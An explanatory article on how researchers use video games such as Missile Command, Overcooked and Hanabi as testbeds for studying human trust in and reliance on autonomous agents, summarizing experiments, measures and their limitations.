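# Video games as testbeds for studying human trust in autonomous agents

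## Why researchers use games to study trust in machines

An autonomous agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions instead of waiting for a command at every step. Researchers often use video games to study how people come to trust such agents. A volunteer plays alongside an artificial teammate, adviser or guide, and the experimenters record when the volunteer accepts or refuses its help and how much the volunteer reports trusting it. This work is part of human factors, the study of how people operate machines, and much of its vocabulary comes from older research on autopilots and factory controllers.

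The practical worry is that people rely on machines when they shouldn't and reject them when they could help. The review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

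### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions matter because people don't need to trust a machine if they know exactly what it will do, and they can follow even a bad adviser without trusting it if they have nothing to lose.

Reliance is an action, such as following the agent's advice or leaving it in control. Lee and See connect trust to reliance with a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the agent shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on the intention if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the action, so anything that intervenes between them can make a person rely on the agent more or less than they trust it.

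Workload is the best-known reason why people's reliance on a machine may not match their trust in it. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. A busy operator may also leave the system running because they have no attention to spare for anything else, as Kohn, de Visser and colleagues note in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of how researchers measure trust. Habit can also affect reliance. The same review cites a proposal that operators prefer manual control but dislike switching between manual and automatic, so they may stay with whichever mode is already running. People also tend to hand a task over when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves, so a fall in trust may change nothing for an operator who has even less confidence in their own skill. Finally, a person might not trust a system highly but still have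 to rely on it because there is no alternative, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out. For example, a player whose only source of information about the next room is a robot will probably listen to it.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. The correlation across people was on average quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied how well the automation worked, better performance raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found that stated trust did not predict use among seventeen military aviators. Trust questionnaire scores and frequency of use are therefore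 weak evidence of each other. Studies that blur the two are also hard to compare. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on research into AI systems that explain their outputs, warns that teams studying "trust" can miss each other's work because one collected ratings and another counted actions.

Trust and reliance are good only when they are calibrated, meaning that a person's trust matches what the agent can do. Lee and See refine this idea with the concepts of resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in the agent's competence produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how far a person attaches trust to particular functions, such as trusting a scouting robot to find doors but not to detect gas.

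The corresponding faults in behaviour are over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance is relying on the agent when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code containing a security hole, despite having the expertise to reject it. Under-reliance is refusing the agent's help when it is right, perhaps because the person overrates their own ability or remembers an earlier mistake by the agent. Older papers call the two faults misuse and disuse.

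An agent's reliability is also distinct from its predictability. Reliability is the share of occasions on which the agent performs correctly, while predictability is how well a person can foresee what it will do, including its mistakes. A robot whose camera fails in every dark room but works in every lit one may have low reliability, yet a player who has noticed the pattern can still work well with it.

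### What a game gives the experimenter

To study trust in machines, an experimenter needs an agent that sometimes fails, people who depend on it, and a way to observe what those people do. Workplaces offer all three, but an experimenter can't make an autopilot fail on purpose with passengers aboard. Researchers therefore use testbeds, which are task environments they build or adapt to control the conditions and record behaviour.

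*Intelligent Agents for Virtual Simulation of Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2015) sets out what such an environment must contain. Its testbed is an online game in which a human and a robot search a town together, and neither can finish the mission alone. The robot goes ahead and checks buildings for threats such as dangerous chemicals. The human follows and searches the buildings for a hostage.

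Most of the designers' choices make trust necessary. The robot works without supervision, so that the player is a teammate and not a remote operator. The player has their own timed search to carry out, because a player with nothing to do would watch the robot. The designers also left out a feature that most games would include, a map that turns red or green to mark a building as dangerous or safe. The player learns whether a building is safe only from the robot's messages, and must decide whether to believe them.

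The robot's mistakes come from a mathematical model called a partially observable Markov decision process. The robot has no direct access to the true state of the town. It holds probabilities about hidden facts, updates them with each sensor reading, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Rescuing the hostage and keeping the teammate healthy both raise the reward, and lost time lowers it. The experimenter controls the quality of the advice by changing the accuracy of the sensors. Suppose, for illustration, that half the buildings contain chemicals, that the sensor misses them 20% of the time, and that it gives a false alarm in 10% of clean buildings. After one clear reading, the probability that chemicals are present is

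(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18.

If the researchers penalize lost time heavily, the robot will declare the building safe anyway, and about 18 of every 100 buildings it clears this way will harm the player. If they give more weight to the player's health, the robot will take a second reading first. So the researchers can make the robot hasty or cautious by adjusting a few numbers.

Mistakes must also have consequences for the player. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people will follow the requests of even an incompetent robot when the consequences are trivial, so in their game misplaced trust can lead to a failed mission or the "death" of the player's character. The most obvious advantage of a game is that no one is harmed, but it is unclear whether losing a character feels anything like danger. Wang and colleagues suggest that a physical robot in the same room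 as the player could raise the stakes. Their paper presents the design of the game, which they had not yet used to gather data on trust.

Later games show how much control and detail this approach allows. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024), people played a browser game in which they hunted for targets with a moving spotlight alongside an artificial teammate. For one group, the teammate's capability stayed fixed at 20%, 50% or 100% through each block of 21 trials, while for the other group its pattern of movement stayed fixed instead. Training took about three minutes, and the software logged the game 30 times a second, far more often than a human observer could.

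When a behaviour is too difficult to program, experimenters may run a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden human plays the part of the machine. This allows more flexible behaviour, but the experimenters lose some control because a person will not act in exactly the same way with each participant.

Games are also cheap to run, and people are willing to play them. Allen, Brändle and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Games to Understand the Mind* that because games are intuitive, researchers can use them to study behaviour in more complex settings than traditional laboratory tasks allow. Salouhou et al. (2026), reviewing games that double as public science projects, add that such games reach large and diverse populations outside the laboratory. But players' interest is limited, and the spotlight game had 63 trials with a teammate because pilot tests suggested that players would lose interest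 if there were many more. Volunteers also lack the training and procedures that pilots and signallers bring to their work, and a three-minute tutorial cannot supply them.

Players' interest in the game can interfere with a study. Wang and colleagues left out points and reported only whether the mission had succeeded, because they wanted players to think about the mission with the robot rather than a personal score.

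### Adapted games, purpose-built games and simulators

Some researchers start from a commercial game. CHAOPT, a testbed for human-machine teamwork cited in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), uses the cooking game Overcooked! 2. The researchers get a polished task that people already enjoy, but can change only what the game's software allows.

Other researchers build their own game, usually with an engine such as Unity or Unreal Engine, which supplies ready-made graphics and physics. The Gaming Research Integration for Learning Lab worked with researchers at Florida Tech on MATTER, a game made in Unreal Engine 4 with US Air Force research funding, in which artificial teammates break the player's trust and then try to repair it. The experimenters decide everything in such a game, including when each agent lets the player down. The drawbacks are that the game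 takes time to develop and that no participant has played it before.

Professional simulators imitate the equipment of a particular job. The Mixed Initiative Experimental testbed, for instance, simulates a military crew station from which an operator directs unmanned vehicles.

Fidelity, the closeness of a simulation to the real task, has several parts, which makes these games hard to rank by realism. A simulation can resemble the job in its looks, its demands or the consequences of a mistake, and can do well on one and badly on another. An excellent flight simulator looks right and demands the right skills, but a crash in it injures no one. Wang and colleagues knew of simulators that modelled a rescue robot's passage through rubble in physical detail. They chose a cruder simulated town because they wanted to study how people respond to a robot's decisions and messages, and the rubble hardly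 mattered for that. Whether such a choice is sound depends on external validity, the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings, which cannot be judged from how the game looks.

### Three ways to measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly. Kohn and colleagues found thirty measures of trust in use and classified them as self-report, behavioural or physiological.

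In self-report, researchers ask people about their trust. They may use a single question, such as how much the person trusted the automatic controller of a steam pump, or a scale like the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, whose twelve items cover both trust and distrust. Self-report is easy and targets the attitude directly, but it usually interrupts the game. Experimenters therefore either ask rarely and miss the changes in between, or wait until the end and rely on the player's memory. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also criticizes questionnaires for giving a static picture of trust. One remedy is to have players periodically indicate whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

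The scales also have faults. Critics have found that the Checklist, the most popular published scale, is biased towards positive answers and is less sensitive than some other scales. Researchers use questions they wrote themselves more often than any published scale. These questions, often a single unvalidated item, make it hard to compare measurements of trust between studies.

Researchers using behavioural measures infer trust from whether players follow an agent's advice, take over control, hand over a task, or double-check the agent's work. A game can build the measure into its rules. In the two search games of *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022), a robot collects targets out of the player's sight, and after each of ten rounds the player chooses whether to add the robot's score to the team's or discard it. In some rounds the robot picks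 a target that loses the team 100 points and gains the robot nothing, while in others it picks one that loses the team 100 points but adds 100 to the robot's own score. Because the team loses the same amount either way, a difference in how often players discard the score would suggest that they react to apparent selfishness and not only to bad results.

Behaviour is imperfect evidence of trust because many causes can produce the same act. People may follow a machine's advice because they trust it, have a heavy workload or were poorly trained. They also become more self-reliant when the risk is high, and may check the machine simply because they have too little to do. Timing is particularly hard to interpret. Researchers read quick acceptance of advice as a sign of trust, but they read a slow reaction to an alarm the same way, reasoning that the person had stopped paying attention.

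Averaging a player's decisions also discards their order. Kohn and colleagues describe how four decisions to comply and one refusal become a "trust rate" of 0.8. A player who refused first and then complied four times gets the same score as one who complied four times, saw something alarming, and refused on the fifth decision, even though the second player may be about to abandon the agent.

Physiological measures record sweat on the skin, heart rate, eye movements or brain activity, and can run continuously without stopping the game. The most common is eye tracking, where frequent glances at the agent's part of the screen suggest that the player does not trust the agent to act unwatched. Sweat and heart rate are harder to interpret because they respond to any stress or effort, and a game may cause plenty of both regardless of the agent. Kohn and colleagues advise against using either as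 the main measure for now. They recommend combining behavioural measures with self-report, an approach they found relatively uncommon.

### The same reliance rate, two different players

Even a clean behavioural record can mislead if the experimenter adds it up wrongly. For example, two people might each make 100 decisions with the same agent, which is right 80 times and wrong 20 times.

| | Player A | Player B |
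|---|---|---|
| Follows the agent when it is right (80 decisions) | 70 | 80 |
| Follows the agent when it is wrong (20 decisions) | 15 | 5 |
| Follows the agent in total | 85 | 85 |
| Over-reliance | 15 of 20 = 75% | 5 of 20 = 25% |
| Under-reliance | 10 of 80 = 12.5% | 0 of 80 = 0% |

Both players follow the agent 85 times out of 100, but Player A can barely tell good advice from bad. Someone who followed the agent at random 85% of the time would, on average, follow it in 68 of the 80 good cases and 17 of the 20 bad ones, which is almost what A did. Reporting only the total would make the two players look equally trusting, and could even make them look well calibrated, since 85% is close to the agent's reliability of 80%.

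If each decision has only two options, so that refusing wrong advice means choosing correctly, Player A gets 70 + 5 = 75 decisions right and Player B gets 80 + 15 = 95. The agent alone would get 80 right, so adding Player A makes the result worse and adding Player B improves it.

The choice of denominator also matters. Player A's 15 mistakes are 75% of the times the agent was wrong but only 15% of all decisions, and a paper could report either number as over-reliance. The first measures how well a player catches the agent's errors. The second also depends on how many errors the agent makes, so it will fall when the agent improves, even if the player is no better at catching them.

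Players who follow an agent's advice do not always rely on it, since they might have chosen the same option anyway. Some experimenters therefore ask for the player's answer before revealing the agent's, and count only the cases where the two differ. This separates the agent's influence from coincidental agreement, but it also changes the task, because few people at work write down their own answer before seeing the machine's.

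Findings from game experiments may not hold where errors have real consequences and the users have trained for the job. To judge whether a finding would hold there, readers need to know what was at stake for the players, who they were, what the experimenters measured, and whether anyone tested the result outside the game.

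## Arcade games that vary how the agent performs

Arcade games suit experiments that change one property of an agent, keep the rest of the game the same, and test whether trust changes. People learn the rules in minutes and rounds are short, so one person can play with several agents in an hour. Reliability is the obvious property to vary, but researchers have also varied how an agent errs (two equally reliable agents can make different mistakes), how it moves, whether it seems selfish and how fast it acts.

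### A missile game with an agent that aims

*Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) used a version of Missile Command, in which missiles fall from the top of the screen towards cities at the bottom. The player aims a crosshair and fires projectiles, which explode in a small circle and destroy any missile inside it. An agent helps by moving the crosshair towards a target, but the player can override it at any moment. Only the player can fire, a rule the researchers added to make players less likely to leave everything to the agent.

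The researchers used a 2 × 2 design, testing four agents that combined two levels of reliability with two levels of predictability. In simulations without a human player, the two more reliable agents hit about 70% of the missiles and the other two about 30%. At each level of reliability, one agent scattered its aim at random around the target. The other had some scatter too, but also a constant bias in one direction, such as above and to the right. The computer picked this direction at random for each player. The researchers tuned the agents so that, at each level of reliability, the biased and unbiased agents did not differ significantly in how many missiles they hit by themselves.

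There were also two baselines. In one the player had no agent, and in the other the agent was flawless, which showed the best a team could do.

Thirty people, most of them postgraduate students, each played under all six conditions. This within-subject design lets researchers compare each player's results across conditions, so differences in gaming skill matter less. The order of the agents varied between players so that practice would not favour any one agent. However, the session without an agent always came first, so players had the least practice when they played alone.

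Each session had three 90-second rounds, with missiles appearing every four seconds in the first round and every second in the last. After each round, the players rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11 and reported their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. As a behavioural measure of reliance on the agent, the software recorded how many seconds per round the player spent moving the crosshair, with more time indicating less reliance.

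| Condition | Missiles destroyed | Player's time in control (seconds) | Trust (1–11) | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 64% | 25.1 | – | – |
| Flawless agent | 98% | 1.0 | 10.6 | 4.8 |
| High reliability, consistent error | 82% | 5.3 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| High reliability, random error | 72% | 10.6 | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| Low reliability, consistent error | 60% | 24.2 | 2.2 | 14.6 |
| Low reliability, random error | 58% | 27.7 | 2.2 | 15.5 |

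The results were clearest for the two high-reliability agents. Players trusted the consistent one 1.5 points more, destroyed more missiles with it and spent half as long correcting it. Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores, was 0.86 for both trust and missiles destroyed, 0.81 for time in control and 0.62 for workload. By convention, anything above 0.8 is large. The pattern of the agents' errors is the likely cause, since both agents hit about the same share of missiles by themselves and players met them in varying order.

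Players seem to have added little to the random agent's performance. Together they destroyed 72% of the missiles, and the agent alone hit about 70%. Players paired with the consistent agent destroyed 82%, more than either the player or the agent managed alone.

Predictability made no difference to trust in the low-reliability agents, both of which scored close to the bottom of the scale, but it slightly reduced workload (d = 0.26). Daronnat and colleagues concluded that they had set the lower level of reliability too low for players to notice how the agents' errors differed. Players did slightly worse with these agents than they had alone, despite the extra practice.

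Reliability had a much larger effect on trust than predictability did. On average across the four imperfect agents, high reliability raised trust by 4.9 points over low reliability, while consistent errors raised it by 0.8 points over random ones. This ratio of about six to one depends on the levels of reliability and predictability the researchers chose, and a smaller difference in reliability or a tighter pattern of errors could have changed it.

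### Why a consistent error is easier to correct

Suppose an agent always aims 60 pixels to the right of the target. Explosions in the game have a radius of 45 pixels, so every uncorrected shot misses. After a few shots, the player notices and starts moving the crosshair 60 pixels to the left each time, so every shot hits the target.

A second agent also misses by 60 pixels every time, but it is equally likely to miss to the right, to the left, above or below, so the same habit works badly.

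| Where the agent aims | Miss without correction | Miss if the player always moves 60 pixels left |
|---|---|---|
| 60 pixels right | 60 | 0 |
| 60 pixels left | 60 | 120 |
| 60 pixels above | 60 | 85 |
| 60 pixels below | 60 | 85 |

A fixed correction raises the average miss from 60 pixels to about 72, so the player would do better to leave the aim alone. To do better still, they must look at where the crosshair has landed on each shot and work out a new correction while more missiles fall. Both agents are equally inaccurate, but the player can learn to correct the consistent one in advance and has to watch the other constantly. That would explain why players reported a lower workload with the consistent agents.

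The average squared error of an agent's aim is its squared bias plus its variance. A person who knows the bias can correct for it in advance, but not for the variance. The agents in the experiment had some of both, so even the consistent ones needed some monitoring.

Equally successful agents can also make different kinds of errors, which a single reliability figure would not show. In *Impact of agents' errors on performance, reliance and trust in human-agent collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey paired people with agents that performed similarly but made different errors. Some prioritized targets in the wrong order, some left targets out, and some aimed less accurately.

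### Inferring trust from the controls

Daronnat and colleagues also tested whether software could estimate a player's trust without interrupting the game to ask. The best single predictor was how long the player was in control. Its rank correlation with the trust rating was −0.80, so ratings were generally lower in rounds where players did more of the aiming. The correlation was −0.73 for workload and 0.61 for the share of missiles destroyed.

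The correlation of −0.80 can be reconciled with the review by Patton and Wickens, who found that people who trust automation more do not necessarily use it more. The correlation pools ratings of five agents that ranged from flawless to nearly useless. Everyone trusted the flawless agent and left it alone, but distrusted the worst agents and took over, which would produce a strong correlation even if trust and reliance were unrelated among people using the same agent. An airline or a railway usually has one system and many operators, so it would need to know whether control time can distinguish a trusting operator from a wary one, which the pooled correlation does not show.

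Time in control also depends on how much correction the agent needs. A player who trusts an agent completely may still nudge the crosshair when they see it is in the wrong place.

The researchers then combined several measures in regression models. The best model used control time, scores, difficulty, workload, age and gender, and had an R² of 0.915. R² is normally the share of the variation in ratings that a model accounts for, so this would be a remarkably good fit, but the figure is probably inflated. A model using only the player's age had an R² of 0.69, even though age hardly correlated with trust (0.08). Results like this arise when a regression has no constant term, because R² then compares the model with a guess of zero instead of the average rating. On a scale from 1 to 11, almost any predictor beats a guess of zero. The correlations are therefore safer evidence than the models.

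### What an agent can do and how it moves

*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* used a spotlight game to try to separate an agent's capability from its style of movement. The screen hid a grid of 49 circles, of which between five and fifteen had a differently coloured centre. The player had 20 seconds to find these with a small spotlight, which was too little time to inspect the whole grid. The agent moved over the same grid and then reported a count, and the player estimated the total.

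The searcher's capability was the share of its finds that it reported, and once players had learned the code, they could tell the level from the searcher's colour. The searcher moved in one of three ways. The "lawnmower" swept the grid row by row, the "random" searcher drifted about, and the "omniscient" one went straight to each odd circle, which looked like random drifting to an onlooker.

Eighty people, with an average age of 20, completed the game and rated their trust after each trial. The researchers rescaled the ratings so that each person's lowest was 0 and highest was 1. For people whose partner's capability changed from trial to trial, average trust was 0.18 at 20% capability, 0.37 at 50% and 0.53 at 100%. For those whose partner's capability stayed the same for a whole block, the averages were 0.22, 0.37 and 0.57. Trust rose with capability, but capability accounted for only about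 a fifth of the variation in individual ratings.

The evidence on movement is much weaker. The researchers left it out of their final models because the design had made it correlate with capability, and including both gave unstable estimates. *Human Trust of Autonomous Agent Varies With Strategy and Capability* (Dekarske and Joshi, 2021) had earlier tested the game on fourteen people, who gave higher trust ratings to searchers whose movements were easier to interpret. However, a searcher that heads straight for every target will find more targets than one that drifts, so players who prefer one style of movement may simply be responding to the number of targets found.

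Maps of where people searched suggest that predictable movement also helped players divide the work without discussing it, because they could foresee where their partner would go. Players working with the lawnmower tended to stay out of its area. With the other two agents, which were more likely to search the centre, players spent more time around the edges. The researchers left a proper analysis of these search paths for later work.

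The 20% searcher was also unreliable but predictable. If it passed over ten odd circles, it reported two. A player who worked out the rule could multiply by five and recover roughly the right number, yet players trusted this searcher least. Perhaps few of them worked out the rule, since nobody told them the percentages, or perhaps many did but still gave low ratings to a partner whose reports were wrong as stated. In Missile Command, players could see a consistent error on the screen and correct it by hand, which is easier than inferring a hidden percentage from a series of counts.

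The order of the trials also mattered. When capability changed from trial to trial, a model that included earlier trials predicted the group's average trust with a typical error of 0.067, compared with 0.097 for a model based on capability alone. Experiments that record trust after every decision track such changes more closely.

### A robot that takes points for itself

Reliability and predictability both concern how well an agent does its job. People may also distrust a teammate that seems to put its own interests first. Psychologists who study trust between people have found that a single failure does little harm to someone's reputation for competence, because competent people sometimes fail, but a single dishonest act does lasting harm to their reputation for integrity.

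In *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021) designed a two-dimensional grid game to test whether people judge robots the same way. They distinguished performance trust (in a robot's ability) from moral trust (in its integrity). The scoring is the same as in the later 3D version, so the robot's mistakes and selfish choices reduce the team's score equally. Players accept or discard the robot's score before seeing what it collected, so they must judge it on earlier rounds.

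Players of the grid game had to memorise what a gold star, a red circle and a pink triangle were worth. For *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment*, the researchers therefore built an office in which these targets became a fire extinguisher, a fire and a life potion. They reported preliminary results from the grid game, in which selfish behaviour had a significant effect on trust, but the office experiment had not yet been run. Any difference between the two versions would be hard to attribute to realism because the grid players took part online for $4, while the office players were to come to a laboratory for a $20 gift card. A robot may also seem more foolish collecting fires than collecting red circles.

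*Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, partly replicated a related game from Robinette, who co-authored both designs. A human and a robot searched for coins over seven rounds, and each round the human chose whether to put their points into the team score or keep them. From the fourth round, the robot either contributed nothing or kept its points for itself. About fifty people played in this part of the study.

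Nagy found no significant difference in overall trust, which averaged 3.81 for the incompetent robot and 3.62 for the selfish one. The more specific ratings differed. By the last round, players rated the incompetent robot's honesty at 5.1 and the selfish robot's at 2.5. They also rated the selfish robot as more competent (5.05 against 3.90), which makes sense because it had found coins and kept them. With only a single question about trust, like the one in Missile Command, Nagy could have missed these differences.

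The players' choices are harder to interpret. In the last round, 17 of the 28 players with the selfish robot kept their points, compared with 5 of the 23 with the incompetent one. Nagy reported no significant difference, but the test compared only seven round-by-round percentages from each group, four of them from before the players had seen any violation. With so few numbers, it had little chance of detecting a gap that opened only in the fifth round. Even if the gap is real, lost trust may not fully explain it. Some players may have kept their points to get even, or because the robot's example made doing so seem acceptable.

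Other experiments suggest that people treat a bad choice differently from a mistake. In the laboratory study *Would You Trust Me Now?*, integrity violations did more damage to moral trust, while competence failures affected performance trust. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, people followed a partner through a simulated military mission and ran into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the hazard or that it had knowingly taken a risky route to save time. The first explanation restored people's belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, but the second restored only belief in its ability. The results were the same whether the partner was a robot or a virtual human.

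Nagy's main experiment also compared five ways the robot could respond afterwards, which were an apology, a denial, an explanation, an offer of compensation and silence. Compensation worked best, according to both the thesis and the journal article *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025). The article appears to report the same experiment, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

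### The same teammate at two speeds

An agent can also be hard to work with because it acts at the wrong pace. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez tested this in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* (2026), using a research version of Overcooked in which two players prepare and deliver onion soup against the clock. Their agent had learned to play by practising with copies of itself. In the first study, it acted on every frame of the game, far faster than a person. In the second, they kept its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, but slowed it down to intervals sampled from human players. After exclusions, 91 people played with the fast agent and 85 with the slow one, and 62 pairs of humans played together for comparison.

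The researchers divided the mixed teams' score by that of human pairs or agent pairs, whichever was higher. The result was 0.13 with the fast agent and 0.75 with the slow one, so the mixed teams scored lower than the better unmixed pairs in both cases. The increase exaggerates the benefit of slowing the agent down, because pairs of fast agents scored far more than pairs of slow ones, making the first denominator much larger. Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the pace did not improve the team's overall performance.

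The agent's speed did change how the partners divided the work. With the fast agent, the humans did more than their share of every task. The slowed agent concentrated on putting onions in the pot while the human plated and delivered the soup. The likely reason is that the agent had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so a human who took many frames to act was unlike any partner in its training. Experiments with the card game Hanabi show that agents trained this way can be difficult partners for other reasons too.

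The study reports performance and how the work was divided, but no results on trust. Players answered questions about their teammate's effectiveness, contributions and behaviour, but the paper does not report the results. Players shared the work better with the slower agent, but this does not show that they trusted it more.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) comes closer to measuring reliance. People in a virtual-reality drone task had help from an assistant that was either fast and less accurate or slow and more accurate. When the assistant misled them, they were right 50.2% of the time with the fast one and 61.1% with the slow one. The paper attributes this difference to immediate, blind compliance with the fast assistant and hesitation with the slow one. But the assistants differed in both accuracy and speed, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference was due to timing.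 Roessling and colleagues avoided that problem by keeping the policy fixed, but they did not report trust, so neither experiment shows how speed alone affects it.

### What a few minutes of play leave out

The Missile Command experiment is good evidence that the pattern of an agent's errors can change trust, reliance and performance even when its reliability stays the same. This would have been very hard to show by observing people at work, because a more predictable machine there may also be more reliable, more familiar or better maintained.

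However, its players had very little to lose. A wrong decision destroyed a cartoon city, and everyone received a £10 voucher. Nagy likewise paid every player the team bonus regardless of the score. Roessling and colleagues paid 20 cents for each soup delivered, which gives players a reason to try but hardly makes them vulnerable in Lee and See's sense. Players might have taken over sooner if they had had more to lose.

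Players also spent only four and a half minutes with each agent, in three rounds of 90 seconds, which may be too short for trust to stabilize. Daronnat and colleagues suggest that longer play could help players calibrate their trust, but might also make them complacent or lead them to reject an agent completely.

Those few minutes did, however, show the players far more agent errors than many operators see. About 157 missiles fell during a session, so an agent that hit 70% of them would by itself have missed about 47. The player could see each error on the screen, correct it and find out at once whether the correction had worked. This is an excellent way to learn that an agent always aims too far to the right. An operator whose system fails once a year would have to learn even a consistent pattern of errors in training.

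## The card game Hanabi and the gap between score and trust

In the arcade games, players could usually see what the agent was trying to do, even when it performed badly. In the card game Hanabi, they have to work out why their partner made each move. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, used Hanabi in 2021 to compare two artificial partners. They found no clear difference in score, but people trusted one partner more. Their larger follow-up study in 2025 changed the likely explanation for the difference in trust.

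### What a hint implies

Hanabi players play as one team. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a pile in each colour from 1 to 5. Each card in the piles is worth a point, so the highest possible score is 25. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. In the experiments described here, a person and an agent held five cards each, played through a computer interface, and could communicate only through their moves in the game.

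On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, spends one on each hint, and gets one back by discarding a card or completing a pile. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and the game ends when no lives are left.

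In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players the colour and number of all 25 cards they need to play, so good players look for meaning beyond a hint's literal content.

Suppose Anna and Ben have already played a yellow 1 but no red cards. Anna sees that Ben holds a red 1 and another yellow 1, which is now useless. If she points out his 1s, he won't know which of the two to play. If she points out his only red card instead, he learns for certain only that it is red. Three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s, so if Ben can see no other red cards, there is a 30% chance that he can play this one.

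But Ben can also ask why Anna spent a token on that card. The most likely reason is that he can play it now, which means it is the red 1. In a similar example, Bard and colleagues add that the player may also infer from the choice of colour over number that one of their other cards is probably a 1 they can't use.

Ben is relying on Anna without being sure what she meant, and the team loses a life if he has misread her. His reasoning works only if they both use hints the same way.

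### SmartBot and Other-Play

The 2021 experiment used two agents, SmartBot and Other-Play. Arthur O'Dwyer programmed SmartBot to hint by fixed rules, which include common human conventions. Other-Play learned to hint through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn the most reward.

Programs often learn Hanabi by playing with copies of themselves, and the copies tend to develop private codes. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained agent took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Agents of this type averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 with separately trained agents.

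Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called Other-Play. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so the researchers randomly relabelled them for each copy of the agent during training. One copy's blue might be the other's red, so a code that depended on a particular colour no longer worked.

The Other-Play paper illustrates its method with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and win only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Partners who have practised together can agree on one of the nine, but strangers choosing among them would match only about one time in nine. Strangers should therefore both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Other-Play likewise favours moves that work without prior agreement.

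The best version of Other-Play averaged 22.07 points when paired with separately trained agents. In a small test, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an agent trained by ordinary self-play.

Relabelling the colours doesn't prevent every private code, because an agent can still give all colour hints the same arbitrary meaning. One Other-Play agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Another tended to name a colour to signal that its partner should save a card. Hu and colleagues considered this second convention easy to understand, but noted that experienced players don't typically use it. If Ben read such a hint the way he read Anna's, he would play the card he was meant to save.

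### The 2021 experiment

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) expected people to prefer Other-Play to SmartBot and to score higher with it. After a practice game, 29 adults played three games with one agent and three with the other. About half met SmartBot first. The experiment was single-blind, so participants didn't know which agent they were playing with. After each game, they rated a series of statements from 1 to 7, and at the end they compared the two agents directly.

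Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709). If the choice of agent had no effect on scores, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 71% of the time.

In the final comparison, however, participants on average trusted SmartBot more, preferred playing with it, and found it more reliable and easier to understand. These differences were significant, and only the question about mental workload showed no clear preference. An article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that all 29 participants clearly preferred SmartBot, but the paper tested only whether the average answer differed from neutral.

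Some participants preferred SmartBot despite scoring far more with Other-Play. The table shows the three who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, followed by the participant with the highest combined score with the two agents. The maximum score over three games is 75.

| Participant | Points with Other-Play | Points with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | Strongest possible |
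| 19 | 68 | 48 | Strongest possible |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | Strongest possible |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | One step below strongest |

Participants' comments suggest why. One complained of giving Other-Play information that "he just throws away", and later saw no point in continuing to work with it. Some players reported a low workload with Other-Play because they had given up on cooperating, so a low workload rating did not always mean the agent was easy to work with. Another participant, quoted by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, called SmartBot "dumb but workable", but thought Other-Play knew the rules and did not play like a member of a team.

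### Novices and experts

Siu and colleagues also divided the participants into 10 novices and 19 experts based on self-rated experience. The novices rated the two agents similarly. The experts rated Other-Play much lower than the novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, but the two groups' ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly.

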